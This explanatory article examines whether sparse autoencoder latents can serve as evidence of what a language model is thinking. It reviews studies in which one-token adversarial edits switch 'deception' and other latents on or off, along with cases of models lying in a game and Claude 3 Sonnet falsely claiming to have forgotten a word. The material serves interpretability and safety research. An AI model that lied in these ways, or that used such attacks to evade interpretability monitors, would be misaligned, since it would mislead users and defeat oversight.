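# Does the adversarial fragility of sparse autoencoder features undermine them as evidence about what a model is thinking?

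## How a dictionary latent becomes evidence about a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. That activity is a long list of numbers with no evident meaning, and the SAE rewrites it as a combination of a few units from a large learned set. Researchers call these units latents (or "features" in many papers) and give each a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "errors in code". A latent fires when its value is above zero. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, and it matters to AI safety because the text a model writes does not reliably show what the model computes.

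Suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether a fee is refundable, and a latent labelled "deception" fires while the model answers. An investigator concludes that the model is deceiving the customer. This conclusion is open to doubt because a one-word replacement found by a search can switch many latents on or off. Some researchers take this adversarial fragility as a sign that latents are unreliable in general. Others reply that nobody chose the customer's words to change the latents. How much the fragility matters depends on which step of the investigator's reasoning it weakens.

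Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of misbehaving models at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Thinking here means the internal states and computations that produce a model's behaviour, and does not imply consciousness. SAEs are no longer the only tool for studying it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turn internal activity directly into sentences, without using latents. They still check those sentences against independent methods, so the more readable output still needs validation.

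### Activations, superposition and the dictionary

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token position, called an activation and written h. The individual numbers in h (neurons, in some layers) usually don't each stand for one concept, so h is hard to interpret one number at a time. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

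The standard explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, one of which stored five concepts in two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour's direction, even when the neighbour is absent. This false reading, called interference, arises whenever the inner product of two directions is not zero (*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, 2026). Superposition can still work if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, because the network can then discard small readings and keep large ones.

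An SAE tries to undo the packing. It has an encoder, which computes the latents z from the activation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the latents:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and φ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. The vector z is usually many times longer than h. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and the set of columns is the dictionary. Training pushes the rebuilt ĥ close to h while keeping few latents active. This objective does not refer to concepts or to what the model goes on to do, so researchers have to establish after training whether a latent tracks something like deception.

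The choice of φ decides what "firing" means. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, which keeps every positive number and replaces the rest with zero. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced SAEs with JumpReLU, which keeps a number only if it exceeds a learned threshold. If four latents have inputs to φ of 2.0, 0.9, 0.85 and −0.3, ReLU lets the first three fire, TopK with k = 2 lets the first two fire, and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 lets only the first fire. If the third input then rises from 0.85 to 0.95, the third latent fires slightly more strongly under ReLU. Under TopK, it starts firing and the second latent goes silent, even though the second latent's input hasn't changed. Whether a latent is silent under TopK therefore depends partly on the inputs to other latents. *BatchTopK Sparse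 Autoencoders* (2024) points out that TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, and offers a variant that lets the number vary.

Two recent works question whether superposition is as severe as the field assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output, rather than what makes them fire, and found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If they are right, the case for replacing neurons with a dictionary is weaker than it looked in 2023. A given latent could still be informative, though, because it can correlate with a concept whether or not superposition made the dictionary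 necessary.

### Four links between a prompt and a conclusion

The investigator reasons from the input to an activation, then to a latent, then to the latent's label, and finally to a claim about cognition.

The first link is from text to activation, and a given model always computes the same activation from the same text. But an investigator can still look in the wrong place, because an SAE usually covers one layer, and the model may represent the relevant concept in a different layer, across several layers, or as something other than a direction. An edit to the text may also change the activation for reasons unrelated to the concept.

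The main danger in the link from activation to latent is losing information. The dictionary reconstructs the activation only approximately, and anyone who reads the latents can't see what it leaves out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that with a dictionary of 16 million latents inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The dictionary may also lack the latent that the investigator needs. According to the same paper, SAEs trained on general web-style text tend to have no good latent for refusing a harmful request, though SAEs trained on chat transcripts do. The one-word attacks also become visible at this link, although their cause may lie in the link before it.

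To label a latent, a person or a language model usually reads the texts on which it fires most strongly and describes what they share. Sharkey and colleagues insist, with good reason, that such a description is a hypothesis. In one experiment they cite, annotators assigned very different meanings to the same direction in a model depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples. Annotators can find plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions. The texts on which a latent fires most strongly are also a poor guide to those on which it fires weakly, which are far more mixed.

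The last step, from the label to a conclusion about the model, is the largest inference. Even an accurate label of "deception" leaves open whose deception is represented and how the model uses that representation. The model may represent deception without deceiving anyone, because the customer mentioned a scam, because it is checking its answer for misleading statements, or because it is recalling that companies sometimes mislead people about fees.

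### Four claims that a latent might support

People who cite latents draw several different conclusions from them, and the conclusions need different evidence.

In a presence claim, we conclude that a concept is present because its latent fired. This requires specificity, which means the latent seldom fires when the concept is absent. In an absence claim, we conclude that a concept is absent because its latent did not fire. This requires sensitivity, which means the latent seldom fails to fire when the concept is present. A latent can have either property without the other. For example, a latent that fires only on the most blatant lies would be excellent evidence of lying when it fires, but we could conclude little about honesty when it doesn't, and honesty is usually what people making a safety argument want to establish.

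*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found an example of this asymmetry. It placed 38 models in a social deduction game, at the point where other players demand to know the model's allegiance and lying is the easiest way to win. All 38 lied at least once. In a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies, while one for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. An auditor who took inactive deception latents as evidence of honesty would have passed a lying model. The paper calls its findings preliminary, and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. The fault could lie in the labels, in the dictionary, or in how a model represents a lie that is part of a game, and the result does not show which.

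A stronger, causal claim is that the concept behind the latent produces the behaviour. Observation cannot settle this, so researchers usually test it by steering, which means setting the latent's value inside the running model and checking whether the output changes. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B, both up and down, and the model kept lying, although steering a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

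*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports the opposite result in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The study used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct a model component's output from its input. Turning down ten latents made the model reveal a secret word in every case where it had been hiding it. Turning the same latents up made 21% of the open answers secretive, but it also made half of the secretive answers open, the reverse of the intended effect. Two features of the design limit what the success shows. First, the model counted as deceptive when it kept a secret that its instructions told it to keep, so the latents may control obedience to a secrecy instruction. Second, the researchers selected their list of 112 latents because steering them flipped an answer, then drew their comparison groups from the same list. The lack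 of a standard definition of a deception latent, which Lim and colleagues acknowledge, could alone explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

The last and most demanding of the four claims, the summary claim, is that the active latents together describe the model's state. This requires the list of latents to be reasonably complete and the strongest ones to be the ones that matter. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on the second condition with an experiment in which Claude 3 Sonnet was asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The model had to connect Bryant to Los Angeles, Los Angeles to California, and California to Sacramento. Latents for the Lakers and for California were among the five whose removal most weakened the correct answer, but they ranked 70th and 97th by activation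 strength. Only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten with the largest effect.

Adversarial fragility threatens some of these claims more than others. A search can produce a false presence claim by making the "deception" latent fire on innocent text, or a false absence claim by silencing it during a lie. Steering is less exposed because the researcher sets the latent's value directly instead of relying on the encoder to infer it from the text. A summary claim depends on the entire list, so an edit that reshuffles the list hurts it most, unless the model's state has changed just as much.

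### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues provide the best early example of how to validate a latent. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model whose middle layer had 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. One latent, A/1/3450, seemed to respond to text in Arabic script. To check this, they built a measure of Arabic script that did not depend on the latent. They used the Unicode blocks that define the script to estimate a likelihood ratio for each token, which is how much more probable the token is in Arabic-script text than in the data as a whole.

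Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, an enrichment of roughly 620 times. The share was 25% where the latent barely fired and 98% where its value exceeded 5. Even a weak firing was therefore strong evidence of Arabic script compared with the base rate, but an investigator who took every firing to mean Arabic script would be wrong three times in four when the latent barely fired.

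Sensitivity was harder to summarise. The latent's value had a correlation of 0.74 with the independent measure over 40 million tokens, but that figure depends on both hits and false alarms. In a random sample, the latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script latent fired on them instead. A third latent handled the first token of characters that the model splits into two tokens. Because the dictionary had divided the script among several latents, the inactivity of A/1/3450 was not enough to show that a text was not Arabic. Showing that would have required knowing about the whole group.

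Bricken and colleagues then tested whether the latent affected the model's output. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. Pinning it to its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers changed the output in a way consistent with the latent's label. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point and found a latent in it whose values correlated at 0.91 with those of the original latent. By contrast, the single neuron closest to the original latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

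This is a strong case, but its strengths do not carry over easily to other latents. The authors say they picked latents that were easy to analyse. Arabic script has an external definition that a short program can apply to millions of tokens without consulting the model or a human judge. Deception has no such definition, so to measure the specificity of a deception latent in the same way, researchers would need a large body of model outputs in which somebody already knew which answers were deceptive. The latent was supposed to provide that knowledge.

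### Safety-relevant latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Seven months later Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on activations from its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

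For concepts without a Unicode block, the researchers had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text around each firing matched the label. It used a scale from 0 to 3 and rated about 1,000 firings for each of four straightforward latents. Strong firings scored well, but weak ones scored lower. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity difficult to quantify because nobody has an unbiased way to generate texts about a concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge latent still fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. They also checked how many concepts of a given kind had a latent. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

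The findings that drew attention were what the authors called safety-relevant features: latents for security flaws and backdoors in code, sycophantic praise, secrecy, manipulation, biological weapons, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Steering gave some support to many of these labels. With the unsafe-code latent at five times its observed maximum, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug. With the secrecy latent at five times its maximum, the model planned in its private notes to lie to the user.

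In a case study close to the investigator's problem, researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have done so. Among the latents active just before the reply, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its maximum activation, the model produced the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also led to a truthful answer. Intervening on latents therefore corrected a false statement, but the latent the researchers had noticed beforehand was not labelled "deception", so a monitor watching for that label could have missed it.

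Templeton and colleagues acknowledge most of the gaps in this evidence. For the safety-relevant latents, they relied on steering and on examples from the twenty inputs that activated each latent most strongly. These examples don't show how often a latent fires during honest answers. Steering typically required values outside the latent's range on ordinary text, which leaves some doubt about its role at ordinary values. Templeton and colleagues also distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. When they asked Sonnet about itself, latents for threatening AI and for ghosts fired, but they warned against inferring malicious goals from this result. A model might use a latent for harmful AI while explaining that its training made it harmless.

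They acknowledged that they had no ground truth for scoring a dictionary and no rigorous way to tell whether the latents faithfully captured the model's computations. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They also said they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety.

They said latents could be used in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use, only if the analysis holds on inputs unlike those used to train the dictionary. They had two encouraging signs. Latents learned from text alone also fired on matching images, and latents often responded both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete instances of it. Neither sign came from inputs designed to make the latents fail.

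## What the adversarial tests found

In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) edited text on purpose to change which latents fire, a test that Templeton and colleagues had not tried. They published a revised version in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, as *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. Changing a single token often replaced most of the latents that had been strongest on a text. How worrying this is depends on what the researchers counted as a change, which latents they picked, and how well they checked that the model's own activations still carried the text's meaning.

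### Robustness as a worst case

Li and colleagues call an SAE robust if similar texts produce similar latents. They measure this by the worst case, which is the largest change in the latents that anyone could cause by editing a text within a fixed budget:

maximise d_z(z, z′) over all edited texts x′, subject to d_x(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here x is the original text, x′ is the edited text, and z and z′ are their latents. The distance d_x is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn x into x′, and ε is the largest d_x allowed. The distance d_z measures how different z and z′ are. A larger maximum means a less robust SAE. Li and colleagues also look for the opposite failure, in which texts with unrelated meanings produce similar latents.

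What we would really like to hold fixed is the meaning of the text, and nobody can measure that directly. The researchers therefore assume that the number of edited tokens tracks the change in meaning. The 2025 version states this formally. It supposes that a correct mapping from texts to concepts exists, writes d_c for the distance between two texts under that mapping, and assumes that two positive constants L₁ and L₂ satisfy

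L₁ · d_x(x, x′) ≤ d_c(x, x′) ≤ L₂ · d_x(x, x′)

for every pair of texts. Taken literally, this is false. A good paraphrase can change every token and leave the meaning alone, which breaks the left-hand inequality. The right-hand one can survive the insertion of "not", which reverses a sentence with one token, but only if L₂ is large, and then it no longer guarantees that a one-token edit preserves meaning. The assumption is better read as a rule of thumb for short edits. The experiments therefore need separate evidence that the edited texts still meant roughly the same thing to the model, and Li and colleagues tried to supply it.

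### The concept overlap ratio

The study uses two kinds of attack. An untargeted attack is meant to move the latents as far as possible from their original values, in any direction. A targeted attack is meant to make them resemble the latents of a particular unrelated text. Either kind can be applied to all the latents together or to a single latent, which the attacker tries to switch on or off.

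Success is easy to define for an attack on a single latent, because the latent either fires or doesn't. For attacks on the whole population of latents, Li and colleagues measure success by the concept overlap ratio, the share of the k most active latents that two texts have in common. They set k to the number of latents that fire on the unrelated text.

Suppose ten latents fire on the unrelated text, so k is 10. If three of them are also among the ten strongest for the original text, the overlap is 30%. A targeted attack that raises the number to six doubles the overlap to 60%, although four of the ten still differ. For an untargeted attack, the overlap is between the edited text and its own original, so it starts at 100%. If the edit pushes seven of the original ten latents out of the top ten, the overlap falls to 30%.

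The ratio doesn't measure how strongly each latent on the list fires. A latent that slips from tenth place to eleventh lowers it as much as losing the strongest latent would, though most investigators would care far more about the second change. The ratio also counts two latents as different even when they stand for nearly the same thing. Bricken and colleagues found more than one latent for Arabic script, and an edit that moved activity from one to another would lower the ratio. A low ratio therefore shows that the list has changed, but we have to look at the labels to see whether an investigator would reach a different conclusion.

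### Models, texts and search

The 2026 experiments used three small open models: Google's Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B, and Meta's Llama3-8B. The Gemma models had JumpReLU SAEs and the Llama model had a TopK SAE. The SAE dictionaries ranged from about 16,000 to 131,000 latents.

The texts were short and came in pairs from four datasets. The researchers paired harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless questions, business headlines with sports headlines from AG News, and positive with negative film reviews from SST2. The fourth dataset was generated, and paired sentences about art and the humanities with sentences about science and technology. For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, the researchers selected 200 pairs whose latents overlapped by less than 30% before the attack (35% for Gemma2-2B), so they attacked each SAE only on pairs whose two texts it already represented differently.

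They added the words "The previous sentence is about" to the end of each text and read the latents at the last token. This encourages the model to gather the sentence's meaning in one place, but it also narrows the test, since an investigator who reads latents at every token of a conversation has more evidence. The shared ending probably also explains some of the overlap between unrelated texts.

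Li and colleagues found their edits by adapting Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search method that other researchers developed to find strings that make chatbots produce harmful text. The search uses gradients to estimate which tokens would move the latents most in the desired direction, tries a sample of these, and keeps the best.

For a text of n tokens, the researchers ran n attacks, each allowed to replace a different token, and one more that added a token at the end. The published percentages are averages over these n + 1 attacks. A real attacker could choose the most vulnerable position, so the averages understate what one edit can do. The search also tries only a fraction of the possible tokens, so it can find a large change but can't rule out a larger one. The researchers ran everything on one graphics processor and expected more memory or more search steps to make the attacks stronger.

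### How far one token moved the latents

After an untargeted attack on the whole population of latents, the edited text shared only about 20–30% of its strongest latents with the original, no more than many pairs of unrelated texts share. The 2025 version, which did not select its pairs by overlap, found an average overlap of 31–33% between sentences from different categories. By this measure, one token was enough to make a text as different from the original as a headline about shares is from one about football.

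Targeted attacks nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text from just under 30%, which still left more than 40% of the list different. The 2025 version found a smaller effect for the same kind of edit. Replacing one token raised the overlap from about a third to a little over two fifths, a relative increase of 25–32%. Adding a suffix produced a relative increase of 56–75%, although on the longer sentences the attacker could add three tokens. Differences in the datasets and in the choice of pairs may explain part of the gap between the versions. In both versions, it was easier to change the list than to make it match a chosen one.

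For the attacks on single latents, the 2026 version selected five latents per task. Li and colleagues could manipulate over 60% of the selected latents, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a latent off. The way they chose the latents matters a great deal here. In targeted attacks, they chose latents that fired strongly on one text of the pair and not on the other. In untargeted attacks, they chose the latents with the lowest values on the original text to switch on, and those with the highest values to switch off. The 2025 tables, which cover Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B on two datasets with ten latents per task, give the results separately:

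| How the researchers chose the latents | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Active on one text of the pair but not the other (targeted) | 56–64% | 82–95% |
| Weakest or strongest on the original text (untargeted) | 0% | 23–34% |

The figure of about 90% therefore does not apply to every active latent. When the attacker targeted the strongest latents on a text, between two thirds and three quarters of the attempts failed. This is perhaps only slightly reassuring for an investigator who relies on those latents. Li and colleagues point out that they may include many that are active on almost every text, which therefore reveal little about any particular one. An investigator would want to use the latents that distinguish one text from another, and those were much easier to silence.

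Li and colleagues attribute the zero in the table mostly to dead latents, which no edit can switch on. The targeted attacks, which were aimed at latents known to fire on some text, succeeded more than half the time. The zero therefore doesn't show that a working "deception" latent would be safe from false alarms.

Attackers found it easier to make a concept seem absent than present, so the difference between the two columns matters most for claims that a concept is absent.

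The attacks worked at more than one layer. In the 2025 version, an untargeted one-token suffix left 18–22% of the original overlap at layer 10 of the two models, and only 6–7% at the deepest layers tested. Imitating an unrelated text became harder with depth. In Gemma2-9B, for example, targeted suffixes raised the overlap from 47% to 65% at layer 10. At layer 40 they raised it to only 39%, though it also started lower, at 16%.

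Attacks are less effective when the attacker cannot inspect the monitored model. Untargeted edits found for one model reduced the overlap with the original by 41–45% when the researchers tried them on the other model, compared with 80–89% for edits made for the model itself. Part of the 41–45% drop may have little to do with the search, because any out-of-place word might disturb the latents to some degree. Comparing the edits with randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the drop is due to the search.

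### What the edited texts looked like

One of the AdvBench requests asked for a tutorial on how to commit insider trading and avoid getting caught. The search replaced "commit" with "Ethereum", the name of a cryptocurrency. This raised the request's overlap in top latents with the question "How do traditional analog watches work" from 28.7% to 57.9%. Most people would still think the edited request was about insider trading, and nobody would think it was about watches.

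In an untargeted attack on the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", the search replaced "Depot" with "UITableView", a term from iPhone programming. The edited headline kept 23.8% of its original top latents. A faithful dictionary should show some of that change, since the edit replaced half of a company's name with computer code.

The same problem is plainer in another headline, "Federated sales decline in August". The target was a headline about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj, and replacing "sales" with "defenses" raised the overlap with it from 27.1% to 61.3%. But "Federated defenses decline in August" could well be a sports headline, so the latents may have changed because the subject did. In one of the 2025 examples, the goal was to make a sentence on Islamic architecture resemble one about autonomous vehicles, and the search added the suffix "UAV AMC algorithms" (a UAV is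 an unmanned aircraft). In such cases, the search seems to have succeeded partly by inserting words about the target subject, and it's hard to count that as a fault in the SAE.

The clearest example comes from a smaller test on latents with clear labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. One latent in Gemma2-9B responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". The text that activated it most strongly describes a stabbed man who grabbed a radio, "which he hurled against a post". Li and colleagues measured this latent at the word "hurled" itself, without adding a closing phrase. When they replaced "several times" with "Mesozoic times" earlier in the sentence, the latent stopped firing on "hurled", even though the word's meaning and the words around it were the same. The published examples cover only two latents, so they show that a well-labelled latent can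 fail in this way, but not how often.

None of these edits looks like something a customer would type by accident. They also show that an attack can meet the metric for success for quite different reasons. For example, a latent may respond defensibly to new words, or it may stop activating without explanation even though its trigger is still in place.

### Did the model's own representation survive?

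If the edits had scrambled the model's activations along with the latents, the changes in the latents would only have reflected that damage. Li and colleagues tested for this in the 2026 version with probes, simple classifiers that are each trained on activations to detect one concept. They trained one probe for each model and dataset. The four concepts were whether a request was harmful, whether a headline was about business, whether a review was positive, and whether a sentence was about art or the humanities. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on unedited texts.

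They then ran each probe on 600 edited texts and counted how often it missed the concept. The largest rise in the miss rate was 4.5 percentage points, for positive sentiment in Gemma2-2B. In Gemma2-9B the largest rise was 1.5 points, and in Llama3-8B the miss rate did not rise for three of the four probes. The business probes' miss rates rose by 1.8 points or less, so edits like "Federated defenses" usually left enough evidence of a business headline in the activation for a probe to detect.

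This is good evidence that the broad subject of the text was still available, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that the attacks did not notably affect the model's activations. Each probe answers one yes-or-no question about a whole text, while an SAE divides the same activation among thousands of latents. An edit could change much of what the activation represents without changing the probe's answer to "Is this about business?", so the latents might be responding to real changes that the probe cannot detect.

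The comparison also favours the probes because the search chose each token for its effect on the latents. A search aimed at a probe might have found tokens that made the probe fail, so the result does not establish that probes are robust and SAEs are not. It does establish that a search can change most of the latents on a text while leaving the text's main subject easy to recover from the activation.

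The 2025 version instead compared the model's own summaries of the sentence before and after an attack, which was possible because the added words prompt the model to say what the sentence was about. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, to check whether the two summaries had the same main topic. It detected no notable change after 93–100% of the successful attacks sampled, depending on the model, dataset and type of edit. Its labels matched the researchers' own for 98 of the 100 pairs they labelled by hand.

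There were exceptions. When the attacker added a suffix containing "differential geometry" to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, Gemma2-9B, like the SAE, lost the original subject and described the sentence as being about the geometry of curves and surfaces. The summary test is also rather coarse, since two summaries can share a topic while the internal states behind them differ in many other ways.

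### Ordinary synonyms

The 2026 version also included a test without an adversary, in which the word changes were not chosen to move the latents. GPT-4.1-mini produced 50 variants of each text, each with a single token replaced by a synonym, and the researchers averaged the effect over the variants.

Depending on the SAE, the variants kept between 66.2% and 73.4% of the original top latents. An ordinary change of wording replaced roughly 30% of the list, compared with the 70–80% that a search could replace. This is the study's most troubling result for anyone who treats the full list of active latents as a description of what the model is representing, because slightly rephrasing the same thought could change the list this much. The best overlap that targeted attacks reached with an unrelated text was only about 15 percentage points below the overlap between a text and its own synonym variant.

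By contrast, synonyms did not switch any of the selected individual latents on or off in any of the five SAEs.

That zero comes only from untargeted synonym tests, in which the researchers selected the weakest latents to switch on and the strongest to switch off. Even the adversarial search couldn't switch on the weakest latents, so we learn nothing from their failure to fire after a synonym swap. The result for the strongest latents is informative, because the search silenced 23–34% of such latents in the 2025 experiments and the synonyms silenced none. This is fairly reassuring about the top few latents on a short text, but the test didn't cover the latents further down. Those must account for most of the turnover in the list, since the selected latents at the top kept firing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a similar pattern in TopK SAEs,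 where a paraphrase mostly removes the latents closest to the selection cutoff.

An investigator's "deception" latent could be in either group. If it is among the strongest latents on the chatbot's answer, the synonym test suggests that a small change in the customer's wording would probably not remove it, but the test doesn't support that conclusion for a latent ranked fortieth.

### How the claims changed between versions

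The paper's 2025 title used the phrase "interpretability illusions", which suggests that the meanings people see in latents may not be there. Its 2026 title mentions only an evaluation of adversarial robustness, which is what the experiments measured.

Li and colleagues also changed their description of what the attacks left intact. The 2025 abstract says the attacks manipulated the latents without notably affecting the model's "outputs", and the 2026 abstract replaces "outputs" with "activations". The new wording fits the switch from the summary test to probes, and it bears more directly on the SAE, which reads activations rather than outputs. But it is also a more ambitious claim, because the 2025 version compared the outputs themselves, while the later probes tested only one concept per activation.

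Their conclusion about monitoring became more cautious. In 2025 they wrote that SAE representations "may be ill-suited" to monitoring and oversight. In the published abstract they added the condition "without further denoising or postprocessing". In a new passage in the discussion, they warn against treating the results as a verdict against SAEs and propose using the attacks to identify unreliable latents and filter them out. The evidence supports the later position better, because the synonym test, which was not in the 2025 version, gives some reason to think that the strongest latents still carry a usable signal, although neither version shows that a filter can isolate it.

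The revision added a model, Gemma2-2B, and two datasets, AdvBench and SST2. It also limited every attack to one token, whereas the 2025 version had sometimes allowed three. The main pattern stayed the same.

### Replications and extensions

In both versions, Li and colleagues predicted that the same weakness would extend to transcoders and to crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained to describe several layers or models at once, because their training does not reward robustness either. This is plausible, but they did not test it. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the study or run its attacks on either tool, so the detailed numbers still come from one research group and three small models.

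Later researchers have mostly cited the finding while studying other questions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), a study of SAEs for image models, includes it among the evidence that SAE concepts are fragile. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) found that routing a language model's activations through an SAE makes the model itself harder to jailbreak.

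## Explaining why a small edit flips a latent

Changing a word can silence a latent for several unrelated reasons, but the arithmetic is always the same. A latent fires if its input, w·h + b, exceeds its cutoff, where h is the model's activation, w is the latent's row of W_enc and b is its offset. A text edit that moves h by δ changes the latent's input by w·δ. If the input is 1.3 and the cutoff is fixed at 1, the latent stops firing once w·δ reaches −0.3. Whether the flip counts against the latent depends on why w·δ is negative.

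### Four causes and what they imply

Suppose the "deception" latent activates while the chatbot answers the customer's question about a fee, but does not activate if someone changes one word of the question.

The edit may have changed the model's state. For example, the new wording may have led the model to answer honestly. In that case the latent was accurate both times, and the flip is evidence in its favour.

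Alternatively, the model may be deceiving the customer just as before, and the encoder failed to activate the latent even though the model's activation had barely changed. This is the most damaging explanation, because the latent missed what it was meant to detect and the list of active latents would not reveal the mistake.

The label could also be wrong. A latent labeled "deception" might track only deception about money, in which case changing "fee" to "seat" could turn it off even though the deception continues. Or it might track secrecy of any kind and fire when someone plans a surprise party. In both cases the latent itself could be reliable, and a better label would make it usable as evidence.

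The latent's input may also have been so close to the cutoff that a tiny change took the latent off the list of active latents. If the cutoff is 1, an input that falls from 1.01 to 0.99 has hardly changed, but the investigator sees the latent disappear. Reading the inputs as well as the list would solve most of this problem.

A single flip can have more than one of these causes. A thin margin explains why a small push was enough, but not where the push came from.

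### Latents near the cutoff

The best evidence that latents near the cutoff are easily lost comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and compared texts with their paraphrases. They grouped the active latents by how far each was above the cutoff. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the latents in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. In an SAE that keeps 128 latents, one ranked 128th, only 0.022 above the cutoff, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content. An investigator loses very little when a latent like this drops out, because it was barely active enough to be kept.

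Close calls, where the last latent kept barely beats the first one rejected, become more common as an SAE keeps more latents. When Huang and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128, the share of texts with almost no gap between the two rose from 10% to 54%, even though the reconstructions improved. A training penalty to widen the gap halved the share of close calls, but it quadrupled the reconstruction error, and rare latents survived paraphrase less often than before (43% of the time, down from 58%). Training the SAE to keep the same latents ranked above the others after a paraphrase worked better. This raised survival from 47% to 56% on new texts in GPT-2, but it brought no gain in Gemma-2-9B.

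Thin margins probably account for much of the turnover that ordinary synonyms cause, but they can't explain some of the flips that Li and colleagues produced by search. In a request for instructions on stealing from a store "without getting caught", replacing the last word with a percent sign and a bracket moved one latent from 5th place to 53,728th. In the headline "Colgate to cut workforce", replacing "to" with "mycelium" moved a latent from 4th to 1,247th. These are successes that the researchers chose to publish, and rank doesn't directly measure how strongly a latent activates. But a latent in 4th or 5th place is well above the cutoff, so something must have pushed it a long way.

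Adding harmless words can also turn off many latents. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) recorded which latents fired at a noun such as "shovel", then added adjectives such as "yellow". Typically 20–60% of the noun's original latents stopped firing, and the losses grew with more adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so we'd expect the noun to keep its latents and perhaps gain a few.

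Many of the silenced latents had been active at earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 80% of these had inputs near zero at the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. These inputs were measured after the edit, so they don't show whether the latents were already near the cutoff before it. Bolik and colleagues also considered interference between directions, which they judged too weak to explain losses of this size. Another possible cause was absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one. If absorption were the main cause, SAEs designed to reduce it should have lost fewer latents, but they showed much the same pattern.

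The remaining possibility is that the model doesn't represent a yellow shovel as "yellow" plus "shovel". On artificial activations made by adding known features together, wide enough SAEs mostly kept the latents they should have. The failure on real text could therefore mean that the model combines concepts in a more complicated way or that the dictionary handles real combinations badly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

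### Labels that do not match

Researchers can test a latent's label by removing the labelled concept from a text and checking whether the latent responds. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test, in which Google's Gemini model rewrote documents to remove what a label described. For a latent labelled "punctuation marks like periods and apostrophes", the rewrites removed about 1% of the latent's activation on average, while changing the other active latents by 22%. For one labelled as the full stop at the end of a sentence, they removed 35% and changed the others by 11%.

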